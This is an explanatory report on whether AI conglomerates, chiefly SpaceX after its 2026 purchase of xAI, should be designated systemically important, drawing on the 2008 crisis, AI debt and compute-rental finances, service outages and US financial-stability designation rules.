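# Designating AI Conglomerates as Systemically Important

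## What an AI conglomerate is, and where the idea of systemic importance comes from

An AI conglomerate is a company, or a group under common control, that develops frontier AI models (the most capable models of their time) and also runs businesses in other sectors, including infrastructure that others depend on, such as cloud computing, communications satellites, rockets or a phone operating system. Since the 2008 financial crisis, governments have designated some banks and other financial firms as systemically important and placed extra duties on them, reasoning that their failure would hurt people who had never done business with them. Should a company that controls both frontier AI and infrastructure have extra duties for the same reason?

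The question became practical in February 2026, when SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought his AI company, xAI.

### What SpaceX owns

xAI came with a good deal attached. It had bought the social network X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, in an all-stock deal worth $33 billion according to Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*. SpaceX therefore took over a chatbot, a social network and some very large data centers in one transaction. The $1.25 trillion was a reported figure for the two companies combined. Both were private and both had Musk as chief executive, so no outside market had tested it.

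SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026), a draft prospectus, gives the fullest description of the merged group. A prospectus is written to sell shares, so its favorable descriptions need discounting, but the company is legally liable for false numbers in it. According to the prospectus, SpaceX has launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit every year since 2023. Much of that mass is SpaceX's own satellites, so the figure overstates how much outsiders rely on its rockets. Its government work is a better measure of that reliance. In 2025, SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the US national security launch program and all five of NASA's crew and cargo missions to the International Space Station.

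Starlink, the group's satellite internet service, had about 9,600 satellites in March 2026, roughly three quarters of all active maneuverable satellites. It served 10.3 million subscribers across 164 countries, territories and other markets. A related service connects ordinary phones by satellite in about 30 countries, and Starshield, a separate network, serves the US government and its national security agencies.

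On the AI side, the group owns the frontier model Grok and X, through which it distributes Grok. Together they had about 550 million monthly users, of whom 117 million used Grok's features. The group also owns Colossus and Colossus II, two data center clusters that supply about one gigawatt of computing power. In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the rival model Claude, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for some of this capacity, including about 325,000 Nvidia chips. After the first three months, either side may end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

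Contracts like that one have changed where SpaceX's revenue comes from. In the first quarter of 2026, its AI unit brought in 17% of revenue. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that by the third quarter the unit, since renamed "Super Intelligence", brought in $7.56 billion of $14.6 billion, or 52%. Starlink and the other connectivity services brought in $5.25 billion, and the launch business $1.77 billion. At the full rate, Anthropic's fees come to $3.75 billion a quarter, about half of the AI unit's revenue, and Google also rents capacity. The unit therefore gets at least as much of its revenue from renting capacity to other AI developers as from selling its own model.

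### Who controls the group, and where Tesla stands

SpaceX went public in June 2026 at an offer price that valued the company at $1.77 trillion (The Daily Record, 2026). Its shares rose 19% on the first day, to $160.95 (Michigan Public, *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever*, 2026). SpaceX reported raising about $85.7 billion (*Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026), a record at the time.

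The new shareholders got very little say. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026) sets out two classes of stock. The Class A shares that the public buys carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. Musk was to hold about 82.3% of the votes after the listing, including those from 1.3 billion restricted shares that he can vote now but will own outright only if performance and other conditions are met. Class B holders also elect a majority of the board. This voting control makes SpaceX a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, and it intends to use the exemptions from governance requirements that the status allows. According to the share counts in SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), Class B made up 39% of the shares but 87% of the votes in October 2026.

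Tesla, Musk's car and robotics company, remains outside the group. Special committees of Tesla and SpaceX spent the autumn negotiating a combination. On December 7, 2026, Tesla disclosed in its *Form 8-K* (2026) that they had failed to agree on terms, including valuation, and had ended the talks. Tesla has dissolved its committee. Berkowitz (2026), in *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms*, cautions that the announcement could itself be part of the bargaining. Berkowitz puts the market value of SpaceX at roughly $1.79 trillion and that of Tesla at $1.62 trillion. Primack (2026), in *Don't count out the SpaceX-Tesla merger*, expects Musk to find a way, since Musk controls the vote at SpaceX and could almost single-handedly raise the offer. Tesla's shareholders would still have to accept it, and Musk has only around 20% of the votes at Tesla, according to Landymore (2026),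 in *Talks Fall Apart to Merge Tesla and SpaceX*.

Tesla and SpaceX have close business ties even without a merger. Tesla invested $2 billion in xAI shortly before SpaceX bought it, and sold xAI $430 million of battery equipment in 2025. The two companies are also working with Intel on Terafab, a project to manufacture AI chips. An official who wanted to designate "the group" would first have to decide which companies belong to it. A test based on majority ownership would exclude Tesla, but a looser one, such as who directs the company in practice, might include it.

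### Vertical integration and conglomerate ownership

SpaceX describes itself as vertically integrated, which is partly true. Vertical integration means owning successive stages of a supply chain. In one chain, SpaceX builds rockets and the satellites they carry, then sells the internet service the satellites provide. In a second, it owns data centers, trains Grok in them, offers Grok to users of X, and hopes to make its own chips.

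The link between those two chains is much weaker. A conglomerate joins businesses that neither compete with nor supply one another, and for now that better describes a company that owns both rockets and Grok. Falcon rockets flew for years before Grok existed, and Grok runs in data centers on the ground. Orbital data centers, which are satellites that carry AI chips and run on sunlight, would join the two businesses. SpaceX expects to launch the first ones as early as 2028 but warns in its prospectus that they may never be commercially viable.

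Observers disagree about how much the connection is already worth. In Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test*, Ali Javaheri, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, called the merged company a "critical infrastructure plus platform business" and argued that launch, broadband, defense work and AI reinforce each other. Hoffman (2026), in *AI revives the conglomerate*, thinks AI could hold together a new generation of conglomerates, but notes that empire-building chief executives usually oversell the synergy and that shareholders tend to notice eventually. Hoffman's caution seems right on the evidence so far, because the largest new source of income since the merger has been renting out data centers, which doesn't require rockets.

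The distinction matters for systemic importance because problems would spread differently in each case. In a vertical chain, a stoppage at one stage halts the next. If the rockets stay on the ground, for example, Starlink cannot replace its aging satellites. Unrelated businesses do not interrupt each other this way, but they share a treasury, lenders and a chief executive, so a bad year in AI could leave the launch business short of money even if it was performing well.

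### How other AI companies compare

Several other large companies combine frontier AI with infrastructure, though none with the same mix. OpenAI and Anthropic own much less infrastructure and get access to it mainly through contracts and shareholdings.

| Company | AI models | Infrastructure that others depend on | What connects the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Grok | Rockets, Starlink, rented data centers | Ownership, since February 2026 |
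| Alphabet | Gemini | Google Cloud, Search, Android | Ownership |
| Amazon | Nova | Cloud computing, logistics, a young satellite network | Ownership, plus shares in Anthropic |
| Microsoft | MAI, and rights to use OpenAI's models | Cloud computing, Windows, office software | Ownership, plus shares in OpenAI |
| Meta | Models from its own laboratory | WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram | Ownership |
| OpenAI | GPT | Little of its own | Cloud contracts; Microsoft is a large shareholder |
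| Anthropic | Claude | Little of its own | Contracts with Amazon, Google and SpaceX; Amazon and Google are shareholders |

Amazon is perhaps the closest match to SpaceX, since it runs a cloud business that thousands of other firms build on and is also building a satellite network. Meta fits the definition least well because it uses its data centers mostly for its own products, although many small businesses in some countries would struggle without WhatsApp.

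The companies in the table are also tied to one another. Google owns shares in SpaceX, according to *SpaceX, xAI merger signals Big Tech's evolution* (Albergotti, 2026), and it rents computing capacity from SpaceX while competing with Grok. Primack reports that Amazon, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia have just invested in Blue Origin, the rocket company that Jeff Bezos founded and a rival to SpaceX, in a funding round of more than $10 billion. Ownership is therefore at best a rough guide to dependence. Anthropic belongs to no conglomerate, but a long failure at Colossus would affect Claude's users, and a test based only on ownership would miss that dependence.

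### What Lehman Brothers and AIG taught

Naming important firms in advance grew out of the events of two days in September 2008. Lehman Brothers was an American investment bank with more than $600 billion in assets. It financed much of this with loans that lenders could decline to renew from one day to the next. When the lenders lost confidence, Lehman ran out of cash. The US government could not find a buyer and did not rescue the bank, which filed for bankruptcy on September 15.

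The damage spread through financial connections that few people had mapped. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that savers considered as safe as a bank account, held about $785 million of Lehman's debt. The day after Lehman's bankruptcy, the fund announced that its shares were worth less than the dollar investors had paid for each. Investors then pulled money even from similar funds that held no Lehman debt. Those funds had been lending to ordinary companies for wages and supplies, and that lending dried up.

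AIG, the largest American insurer, came within hours of failing on September 16. Its insurance businesses were mostly sound, but a small unit, AIG Financial Products, had sold guarantees on mortgage-linked securities to banks around the world. As those securities lost value and rating agencies downgraded AIG, the banks demanded more cash collateral than the group could raise. State regulators watched the insurance subsidiaries, and a federal regulator of savings banks oversaw the whole group, but neither had grasped what the small unit could do to the rest. The Federal Reserve lent AIG up to $85 billion in return for nearly 80% of the company, and government commitments later grew to about $182 billion. Taxpayers eventually got the money back with a profit, but that outcome was uncertain at the time.

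AIG is the closer precedent for an AI conglomerate. It was a group of useful businesses, nearly brought down by one unit in a different line of work, and no regulator had a view of the whole group.

Governments had had to choose between a chaotic bankruptcy and an expensive rescue over a weekend, with poor information. Once a panic has started, it is hard to raise capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, or to draw up a sensible plan for winding a company down. Both have to be in place beforehand, so somebody has to decide in advance which firms need them. In 2010 the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of financial regulators with the power to pick out important financial companies that are not banks. In November 2011 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators and central banks from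 the major economies, published its first list of global systemically important banks, which had 29 names.

Four terms from that period recur in the debate about AI companies. The first is systemic risk, the risk that trouble at one firm or in one activity spreads and damages a whole system, such as finance or the wider economy. Size alone does not create this risk, because a large company can fail without much harm to outsiders if its customers can go elsewhere and its lenders can bear the loss.

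Designation is a formal government decision that a named firm meets a test of importance and must take on extra duties. Unlike an ordinary rule, which binds every firm in an industry, designation requires officials to make and defend a judgment about one company.

Substitutability is how easily and quickly customers could replace what a firm supplies. It varies widely within a single conglomerate. Someone who uses Grok to draft letters could switch to another chatbot within minutes. But NASA could not quickly find another American spacecraft to carry its astronauts to the space station on a regular schedule, and a ship in mid-ocean that relies on Starlink would have few equally fast alternatives.

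Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when others are expected to bear the losses. It is the usual objection to designation. If the government announces that a company is too important to fail in a disorderly way, lenders may take this as a promise of rescue, charge the company lower interest rates, and let it borrow more than it should.

### Financial failure, interruption and concentrated power

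People who call a company such as SpaceX "too important" can mean at least three things, and the remedies differ.

One worry is financial failure, in which the company cannot pay its debts and the resulting losses or bankruptcy harm others. Lehman and AIG are the model cases, and the duties imposed after 2008 mainly address this worry by making large firms hold more capital and plan for their own collapse. SpaceX is growing and recently profitable, but it spent $19.6 billion on capital projects in a quarter when it took in $14.6 billion of revenue.

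A solvent company can still stop providing service. In July 2025 a software fault took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours, although SpaceX was in no financial danger. More capital would not have restored service sooner. A cyberattack or a rocket defect that grounded the Falcon fleet could interrupt service for longer. Backup systems, testing and customers having a second supplier would help, and government rules for power grids and telephone networks are a better source of ideas than banking law.

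Concentrated power is another concern, even when the company is rich and runs smoothly. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Whether or not the decision was wise, a private individual made it in the middle of a war, and no voter or shareholder could overrule it. The Anthropic contract also gives SpaceX commercial power over a direct competitor, because SpaceX can withdraw a large block of computing capacity on 90 days' notice. Albergotti saw no obvious monopoly problem in joining SpaceX and Tesla, because their businesses are so different, but still expected the result to be "an extremely powerful company without any real competitors". Bank-style designation would do little to address this concern, because a company with ample capital and a well-rehearsed bankruptcy plan would still have the same person in charge.

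Easing one of these worries can make another worse. Tesla has the stronger income statement and balance sheet of the two companies, as Primack notes, so a merger might well have made SpaceX less likely to fail. It would also have put cars, humanoid robots and a large battery business under the control of the person who already decides where Starlink works.

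## How trouble at an AI conglomerate would spread

Trouble at an AI conglomerate could reach outsiders through three channels. In the financial channel, lenders, suppliers and shareholders lose money, and some then cut back their dealings with everyone else. In the operational channel, a model, cloud or satellite service stops working, disrupting the people and companies that rely on it. In the internal channel, an AI unit that needs cash takes it from a sound infrastructure business in the same group or loads that business with debt.

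### Who would lose money

In August 2026 Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether AI was becoming another sector that was too big to fail. *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming 'too big to fail'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the industry had grown large enough for policymakers to discuss it at a macroeconomic level, and that he suggested comparing its spending with earlier booms. Schmid was asking about a whole sector, whereas designation applies to individual firms. Twenty mid-sized companies that all borrowed against the same kind of chip could do as much damage as one giant company, and a list of systemically important firms might include none of them.

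In *Understanding AI's More Dangerous Phase*, a note from the investment firm Bridgewater, Jensen expected Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to invest a combined $650 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, includes Oracle as well and puts the total at about $700 billion. SpaceX adds about $70 billion for the year, according to figures Gerut cites.

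At first the big technology companies paid for most of this from their own cash flow. Jensen warned in late 2025, in *The AI Boom Has Reached a More Dangerous Phase*, that growth at this pace would need more and more outside money, and it has. According to Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026), JPMorgan's analysts had counted $165 billion of debt financing for the largest cloud companies, data centers and chipmakers by mid-June 2026, already $27 billion more than in all of 2025.

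Suppose that customers pay less for AI computing than a borrower expected. Shareholders lose first, because they own only what is left after the debts. If the borrower cannot repay or renew its loans, bondholders and banks lose too, and how much they recover depends on the price of used AI chips when many owners want to sell. Some of the lenders are private credit funds, which lend to companies without going through a bank or the public bond market. Ramzanali points out that much of their money comes from pensions, life insurance and retirement accounts, so the losses may eventually reach retirees who have never heard of the borrower. Chipmakers and builders also lose orders, and lenders that have taken losses charge other companies more to borrow.

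That last step can happen without any default. CoreWeave is a "neocloud", a company that rents out AI chips, and it has borrowed heavily to buy them. In mid-October 2026 investors grew alarmed about its debts. Bonds it had issued at a yield of 9.675% fell in price until they yielded 15%, according to Bao Yilong in *“股债双杀”的CoreWeave*, a report for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn. The price of insurance against a CoreWeave default implied a more than 60% chance of one within five years.

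Bonds of several other data center companies fell to their lowest prices since issue, and the average yield on low-rated corporate bonds of every kind reached 8.41%, an 18-month high. High interest rates explain part of this. In *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, Phillips and Peck (2026) described CoreWeave as an early warning for AI investment generally. A Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026) treated the episode as a test of how private lenders had priced the boom.

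CoreWeave is not a conglomerate, and SpaceX's lenders are far better protected than CoreWeave's. In mid-2026 SpaceX had about $39.3 billion of debt and finance leases against roughly $100 billion of cash and investments, according to a note from the broker XTB.

### Investment loops

Some AI companies are funded through what Ramzanali calls circular equity financing, in which company A buys shares in company B and B spends the money on A's products. For example, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which then orders $10 billion of its chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although it supplied the cash itself. In substance, it has exchanged chips for a stake in its customer. The new sales may lift its share price, and the developer can show banks its new equity and chips when it asks for a loan.

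If the developer's prospects worsen, the chipmaker's stake in it falls in value at the same time as the developer's orders stop. If the chipmaker had sold to an unrelated customer for cash, it would have lost only the future orders. Investing in a customer also makes it harder for outsiders to tell how much real demand there was.

SpaceX is part of several of these loops. Nvidia supplies its chips and owns some of its shares (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *SpaceX, Adding It Up*). Google is both a shareholder and a customer of SpaceX. It also owns part of Anthropic, which pays SpaceX, which pays Nvidia. In the second quarter of 2026, a single customer, apparently Anthropic, supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue (The Next Web, *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*). At the full contract rate, Anthropic's fees would have made up about 25% of revenue in the third quarter.

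A loop does no harm if people outside it eventually pay enough for AI to cover the cost of the chips. The main uncertainty is whether they will. Ramzanali contrasts trillions of dollars of planned investment with 2025 revenues of $13 billion at OpenAI and $4 billion at Anthropic, but those revenue figures are out of date. Anthropic has since agreed to pay SpaceX alone $15 billion a year, which it could hardly do on its 2025 revenue. Craig Moffett, an analyst quoted in EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026), argues that the construction needs customers outside the technology sector. SpaceX did not disclose in its third-quarter filing how much of its AI revenue came from such customers.

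### 2000 or 2008?

Ramzanali describes two versions of an AI crash. The milder one resembles the dot-com bust of 2000, when the Nasdaq index lost 80% of its value in two and a half years and took 15 years to regain its peak. Cloud companies halt construction and fire workers, neoclouds and builders fail, and people with retirement savings in shares lose money, but the technology industry takes most of the damage. The severe version is closer to the crisis of 2008, when nearly nine million Americans lost their jobs. Creditors lose heavily as well, banks lend less to businesses that have nothing to do with AI, and some investment funds and insurers become insolvent. Households and companies cut their spending, which puts more firms out of business.

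How far losses spread depends mostly on who has borrowed. A shareholder whose stock halves in value is poorer but owes no more than before. Banks like Lehman had borrowed so much that a modest fall in the price of their mortgage securities wiped out their capital and forced them to sell, which pushed prices down further.

SpaceX has already experienced something like the milder case. By early August, its shares had fallen by roughly half from their June peak, Fortune (2026) reported. The company was worth about $2.1 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so the paper loss was more than $1 trillion, well above the entire balance sheet of Lehman Brothers. Starlink stayed on, SpaceX kept building data centers, and by December the shares were back near their offer price. But Musk and other insiders held much of the stock and could not yet sell it, so the loss affected fewer household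 budgets than an equal fall at a widely held company would have.

A fall in the share prices of all the AI companies would do more harm than a fall at just one. The seven largest technology companies make up about 35% of the US stock market, and Ramzanali cites an estimate that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust could erase more than $20 trillion of American household wealth. People spend less when they feel poorer, and Jensen adds that companies whose shares have fallen find it harder to raise capital and so stop investing, as happened in 2000.

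Estimates differ on how much the economy would lose if the investment stopped. Ramzanali attributes over 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025 to AI-related investment, and Jensen about a third of growth that year. The lower figure seems more credible, since money spent on foreign-made chips adds little to American output.

Official opinion is divided too. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, has warned that an AI bust could hit credit markets as hard as the 2008 crisis did because so much of the construction depends on debt and circular deals, Stanciuc reports. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee was more measured in December 2025. It noted that outside financing, mostly debt, might cover about half of AI infrastructure spending over five years, and that losses on this lending could add to the damage from a fall in share prices.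 In March 2026, just over six months before CoreWeave's bonds reached distressed levels, the U.S. Financial Stability Oversight Council heard a briefing on AI investment and private credit. Its members "noted the resilience of the financial system", according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on March 25, 2026* (2026).

For now, a crash would probably be larger than the dot-com crash of 2000 but begin the same way. It could become more like the 2008 financial crisis if borrowing keeps growing faster than AI revenue and the debt ends up with institutions that have themselves borrowed. In private credit, outsiders cannot easily check whether such institutions hold the debt. These risks depend little on whether a company is a conglomerate. An AI conglomerate that funds itself mainly with shares is less dangerous to lenders than a much smaller neocloud with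 heavy debts.

### When a service stops

An interruption spreads more simply. When a shared component fails, the services built on it also fail, and their customers then discover that they depended on a company they had never dealt with.

Amazon's cloud outage of October 20, 2025 followed this course. Two automated programs that maintained the address records for a widely used database service in northern Virginia conflicted and left a record blank, so other software could not find the database. Engineers restored the record in under three hours, but by then the system that starts new servers had built up a backlog, and Amazon needed about 15 hours in all to restore normal service. The outage disrupted Snapchat, the messaging app Signal, the payment service Venmo and customers of Lloyds Bank in Britain, and users in dozens of countries reported faults. Almost all customers waited for Amazon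 to recover rather than switch to another cloud that day, because moving a large system takes months.

Starlink's outage in July 2025 was much shorter, at about two and a half hours, but it was worldwide. Internal software that runs the core of the network had failed. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces reported that terminals had gone down along the entire front. Most customers got service back the same day without doing anything. Starlink has since doubled its subscribers, so the same fault would now affect about twice as many people.

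The most important interruption of an AI model so far was caused by export controls rather than a technical failure, so a spare data center would not have helped customers. In June 2026, the US government blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under these controls, according to Claims Journal. Anthropic objected that the measures were excessive for the safety problems officials had identified.

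Claims Journal does not report how long the withdrawal lasted or how many of those customers switched to other models, so the episode is limited evidence of how quickly customers can switch. Anthropic had also released Fable 5 for general use only on June 9, which left businesses at most three weeks to build anything that depended on it. Withdrawing a model that companies had built into their work over two years would be a harder test of their ability to switch.

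A software company that has prepared to use several AI models can switch between them in days. In June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy, less than five days' notice that it would lose most of its direct access to Claude. The tool kept working. Windsurf offered Google's Gemini at a discount, and customers who wanted Claude had to connect their own accounts. A bank or hospital that has tested one model for a sensitive task might need weeks or months to approve another.

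Jensen found that demand for computing far exceeded supply in early 2026. If it still does, rivals could absorb one departing Claude customer but not all of them at once. An official order might also remove several models together. In the same period, OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Customers who had signed up with two American suppliers as a precaution could find both restricted for the same reason.

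### Which services are hard to replace

General-purpose chatbots such as Grok are the easiest part of an AI conglomerate to replace, at least for individuals. X is harder to replace because people who leave cannot take their audience with them, but a week without it would seriously harm few people.

Computing capacity is hard to replace when a customer needs a great deal of it. A small firm can rent a few chips from dozens of suppliers, but Anthropic would have to replace about 325,000 if SpaceX gave its 90 days' notice, and few companies have that many idle. Cloud databases are even harder to leave quickly, because customers have built their records and software around one provider's system.

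How easily customers could replace Starlink depends on where they are. A household in a city with fiber can change provider within days, but a remote clinic or an army unit in the field may have nothing comparable. Rockets are harder to replace than almost anything else SpaceX sells, and Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) found that the company still had few credible competitors. Launch customers have more time than Starlink customers, because a three-week delay to a satellite seldom hurts anyone, but a year-long grounding could leave the space station short of crew.

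SpaceX spends the most on its AI unit, which, apart from its large computing contracts, is the part of the group that outsiders could most easily do without. The harm the unit could do to the rest of the company is a greater concern than Grok going offline.

### What the AI unit could do to the rest of SpaceX

xAI had plenty of debt and little revenue when SpaceX bought it, and Bloomberg noted that much of the revenue came from Musk's other businesses. It was not out of cash, having raised $20 billion from investors in January 2026, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026) reported. But about $17.5 billion of debt came with it. Octus' *SpaceX Lines Up $20B Goldman Sachs-Led Bridge Loan* traces roughly $12.5 billion of this to Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022, and the other $5 billion to loans and bonds that xAI raised in June 2025 to build up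 its AI business.

In March 2026 SpaceX took out a bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to last until longer-term money arrives. The $20 billion, 18-month loan replaced two loans to X and three borrowings by xAI, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX refinanced debt with stopgap $20 billion loan before IPO filing* (2026). In June SpaceX set out to sell bonds, mostly to repay the bridge loan, and according to Fortune it raised $25 billion.

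The refinancing roughly halved the cost of the debt, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs*. X's lenders had lent to a social network and would normally have had a claim only on that business if it failed. Octus' sources expected SpaceX itself to owe the new loan, which would make the company that flies NASA's astronauts responsible for debt from the purchase of Twitter.

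The Next Web lists another $9 billion of "other financings", partly linked to AI equipment. Some of these are failed sale-leasebacks, in which a company sells equipment to an investor and rents it back on terms that require the company to record the deal as a loan.

SpaceX's prospectus breaks down the results by unit:

| Unit | Operating profit or loss, 2025 | Capital spending, 2025 | Operating profit or loss, first quarter 2026 | Capital spending, first quarter 2026 |
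|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink and other connectivity | $4.4 billion profit | $4.2 billion | $1.2 billion profit | $1.3 billion |
| Rockets | $0.7 billion loss | $3.8 billion | $0.7 billion loss | $1.1 billion |
| AI, including X | $6.4 billion loss | $12.7 billion | $2.5 billion loss | $7.7 billion |
| Whole group | $2.6 billion loss | $20.7 billion | $1.9 billion loss | $10.1 billion |

Without AI, the group would have earned an operating profit of about $3.8 billion in 2025. SpaceX did not yet own xAI that year. Its accountants combined the two companies' past results after the merger, as the rules require for companies under common control, so the 2025 figures are not evidence that Starlink paid xAI's bills. The combined businesses' operations brought in $6.8 billion of cash, about a third of what they spent on capital projects, and investors and lenders supplied the rest. In the first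 three months of 2026, the group's cash fell from $24.7 billion to $15.9 billion.

The AI unit's losses then shrank quickly. It lost $1.26 billion in the second quarter, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In the third quarter, Starlink and the other connectivity services earned $2.37 billion of the group's $2.79 billion operating profit, so the AI and rocket units together must have made about $0.4 billion. On operating results alone, the satellite business is no longer supporting a failing AI business.

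AI took 61% of SpaceX's capital spending in 2025 and 84% in the third quarter of 2026, when the AI unit spent $16.4 billion on projects against $7.56 billion of revenue. Starlink's profits could not cover that gap even if the rockets cost nothing. SpaceX's $100 billion of cash at mid-year would pay for about five quarters of capital spending at the third-quarter rate, before counting any income or new loans.

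So the AI unit draws on the group's credit more than on its current profits. In October Musk announced a $40 billion debt deal to buy AI chips, which he credited to SpaceX's investment-grade rating and its income from rockets and Starlink (MarketWatch, *Musk says SpaceX landed a $40 billion debt deal*, 2026). He said lenders had almost entirely stopped funding companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers. Cape Fear Advisors had already pointed out that the rating on such a loan could depend on the borrower's own credit, on contracts with the chips' future users, or on Nvidia's credit. If Musk's explanation is right, the rating depends at least partly on SpaceX's own credit, and the satellite business is helping to support debt for chips.

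This arrangement makes the AI unit less likely to fail, because a stand-alone neocloud would have struggled to borrow so much in the same month. But a failure would also do more damage, because lenders could seek repayment from Starlink and the rocket business.

Gerut cites forecasts that SpaceX's debt will rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. The 2025 figure is too high. It matches the total liabilities in the prospectus, which cover everything the company owes, while Pau and Weinberg put its borrowing at about $23 billion in *SpaceX Debt Jumped to $23 Billion Last Year*. The 2029 forecast may be inflated in the same way, but even half of it would be several times the company's current debt.

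Suppose demand for AI computing drops in 2028 and the largest customers give their 90 days' notice. The AI unit would lose much of its revenue within a few months but would still owe interest and payments for chips already ordered. Management would use Starlink's profits to cover them and look for spending to postpone. Starlink would have little money to spare, since analysts expect the connectivity business's capital spending to reach $22.8 billion that year, more than five times the 2025 level. Subscribers would notice nothing at first. But a Starlink satellite lasts only about five years, so if the company put off replacing satellites to pay for idle chips, the network would get thinner each year, and service would be worst in places that have no alternative.

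## The US test for designating a financial company, and why most AI companies fall outside it

The Financial Stability Oversight Council could not legally designate SpaceX today, because section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act lets it designate only financial companies. Designation places a company under Federal Reserve supervision and stricter financial rules. Section 113 is nevertheless the main American precedent for singling out individual companies outside banking, and its short history gives some idea of what would happen if Congress wrote a similar law for AI.

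### Grounds, votes and appeals

Under the U.S. Code, the Council can designate a company on either of two grounds. The first is that "material financial distress" at the company could threaten the financial stability of the United States. The second is that the company's activities could do so even without distress, because of their nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix. The Council relied on the first ground for all four companies it has designated. The second would suit an AI conglomerate better because it could cover a solvent company whose service stops. But the stoppage would have to endanger the financial system, so a Starlink outage that left ships and soldiers without internet would not be enough.

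The Council must weigh eleven factors. Three concern how the company funds itself: its leverage (how much it borrows relative to its shareholders' money), its off-balance-sheet exposures, and its liabilities, especially short-term ones. Three more concern its place in the financial system: its dealings with other large financial companies, its financial assets, and whether it owns assets or manages them for clients. Two cover how much households, businesses, local governments and poorer communities depend on it for credit. The last three are the scale and mix of its activities, the extent to which financial regulators already oversee it, and any other risk-related factor the Council thinks appropriate. Congress plainly had lenders and insurers in mind. The Council could consider the number of hospitals that run on a company's software only under the broad factor covering activities or the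 final catch-all.

The Council's ten voting members are the Treasury Secretary (the chair), the heads of eight federal financial regulators, and an independent insurance expert. A designation needs the votes of two thirds of the members then serving, or seven when all ten seats are filled. The Secretary's vote must be among them, so the Secretary can veto any designation. Each agency head votes alone, even if a bipartisan commission runs the agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025).

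Before a designation becomes final, the Council must send the company its reasons in writing. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority to require supervision and regulation of certain nonbank financial companies* (2011), the company then has 30 days to request a hearing. The Council must schedule the hearing within another 30 days and make a final decision within 60 days of it. These steps can delay the decision by about four months. In an emergency, two thirds of the members, again including the Secretary, can waive them and hear the company afterwards.

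A designated company can also sue within 30 days. The judge may decide only whether the Council's decision was "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means that the Council ignored something important or failed to give adequate reasons. The Council must review every designation each year, and it can lift one by the same two-thirds vote required to impose it.

### The 2012 screen

The Council began in 2012 with a simple numerical screen to decide which companies deserved a closer look. A financial company got through to the next stage if it had at least $50 billion in total assets and met at least one of five other thresholds:

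- $30 billion in credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against default, written on the company's own debt
- $3.5 billion in derivative liabilities
- $20 billion in outstanding debt
- assets of at least 15 times its equity
- debt due within a year equal to at least 10% of its assets.

SpaceX would pass the screen if it applied to them. The company had roughly $100 billion of cash and investments in mid-2026, twice the required assets, and the $25 billion of bonds it sold in June would be enough to meet the debt threshold. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would pass too, so the obstacle to designating these companies is the kind of business they do.

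Companies flagged in the screen went through two more stages. The Council first consulted their regulators and studied existing information, then collected confidential data from the companies that still concerned it. It kept the companies' names secret until it made a final decision, because news that the government considered a company dangerous could itself frighten lenders.

### How four companies got in and out

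The Council designated its first two companies, AIG and GE Capital, in July 2013. AIG had shrunk since its rescue and had wound down most of the derivatives business that nearly destroyed it, so the Council worried more about its ordinary insurance. AIG still had over $500 billion of assets, and many customers could cash in their life insurance and annuity policies early. If enough of them did so in a panic, AIG would have to sell bonds quickly, which would push down prices for other holders.

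GE Capital is the most useful precedent for an AI conglomerate. It was the finance arm of General Electric, which also made jet engines, turbines and medical scanners. GE Capital had about as many assets as AIG, lent to many American businesses, and borrowed heavily through commercial paper, which is short-term corporate debt that money market funds buy. When that market froze in 2008, GE Capital needed government guarantees to keep borrowing. The Council later designated GE Capital but not its parent, so bank regulators did not have to supervise General Electric's manufacturing businesses.

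General Electric decided in 2015 to sell most of GE Capital. By June 2016, when the Council ended its designation, GE Capital had disposed of $272 billion of assets and cut its short-term funding by 86%, according to the Congressional Research Service. This is the best evidence that designation can make a company safer, though not conclusive, because General Electric's shareholders had disliked the finance business since 2008 and management might have sold it anyway.

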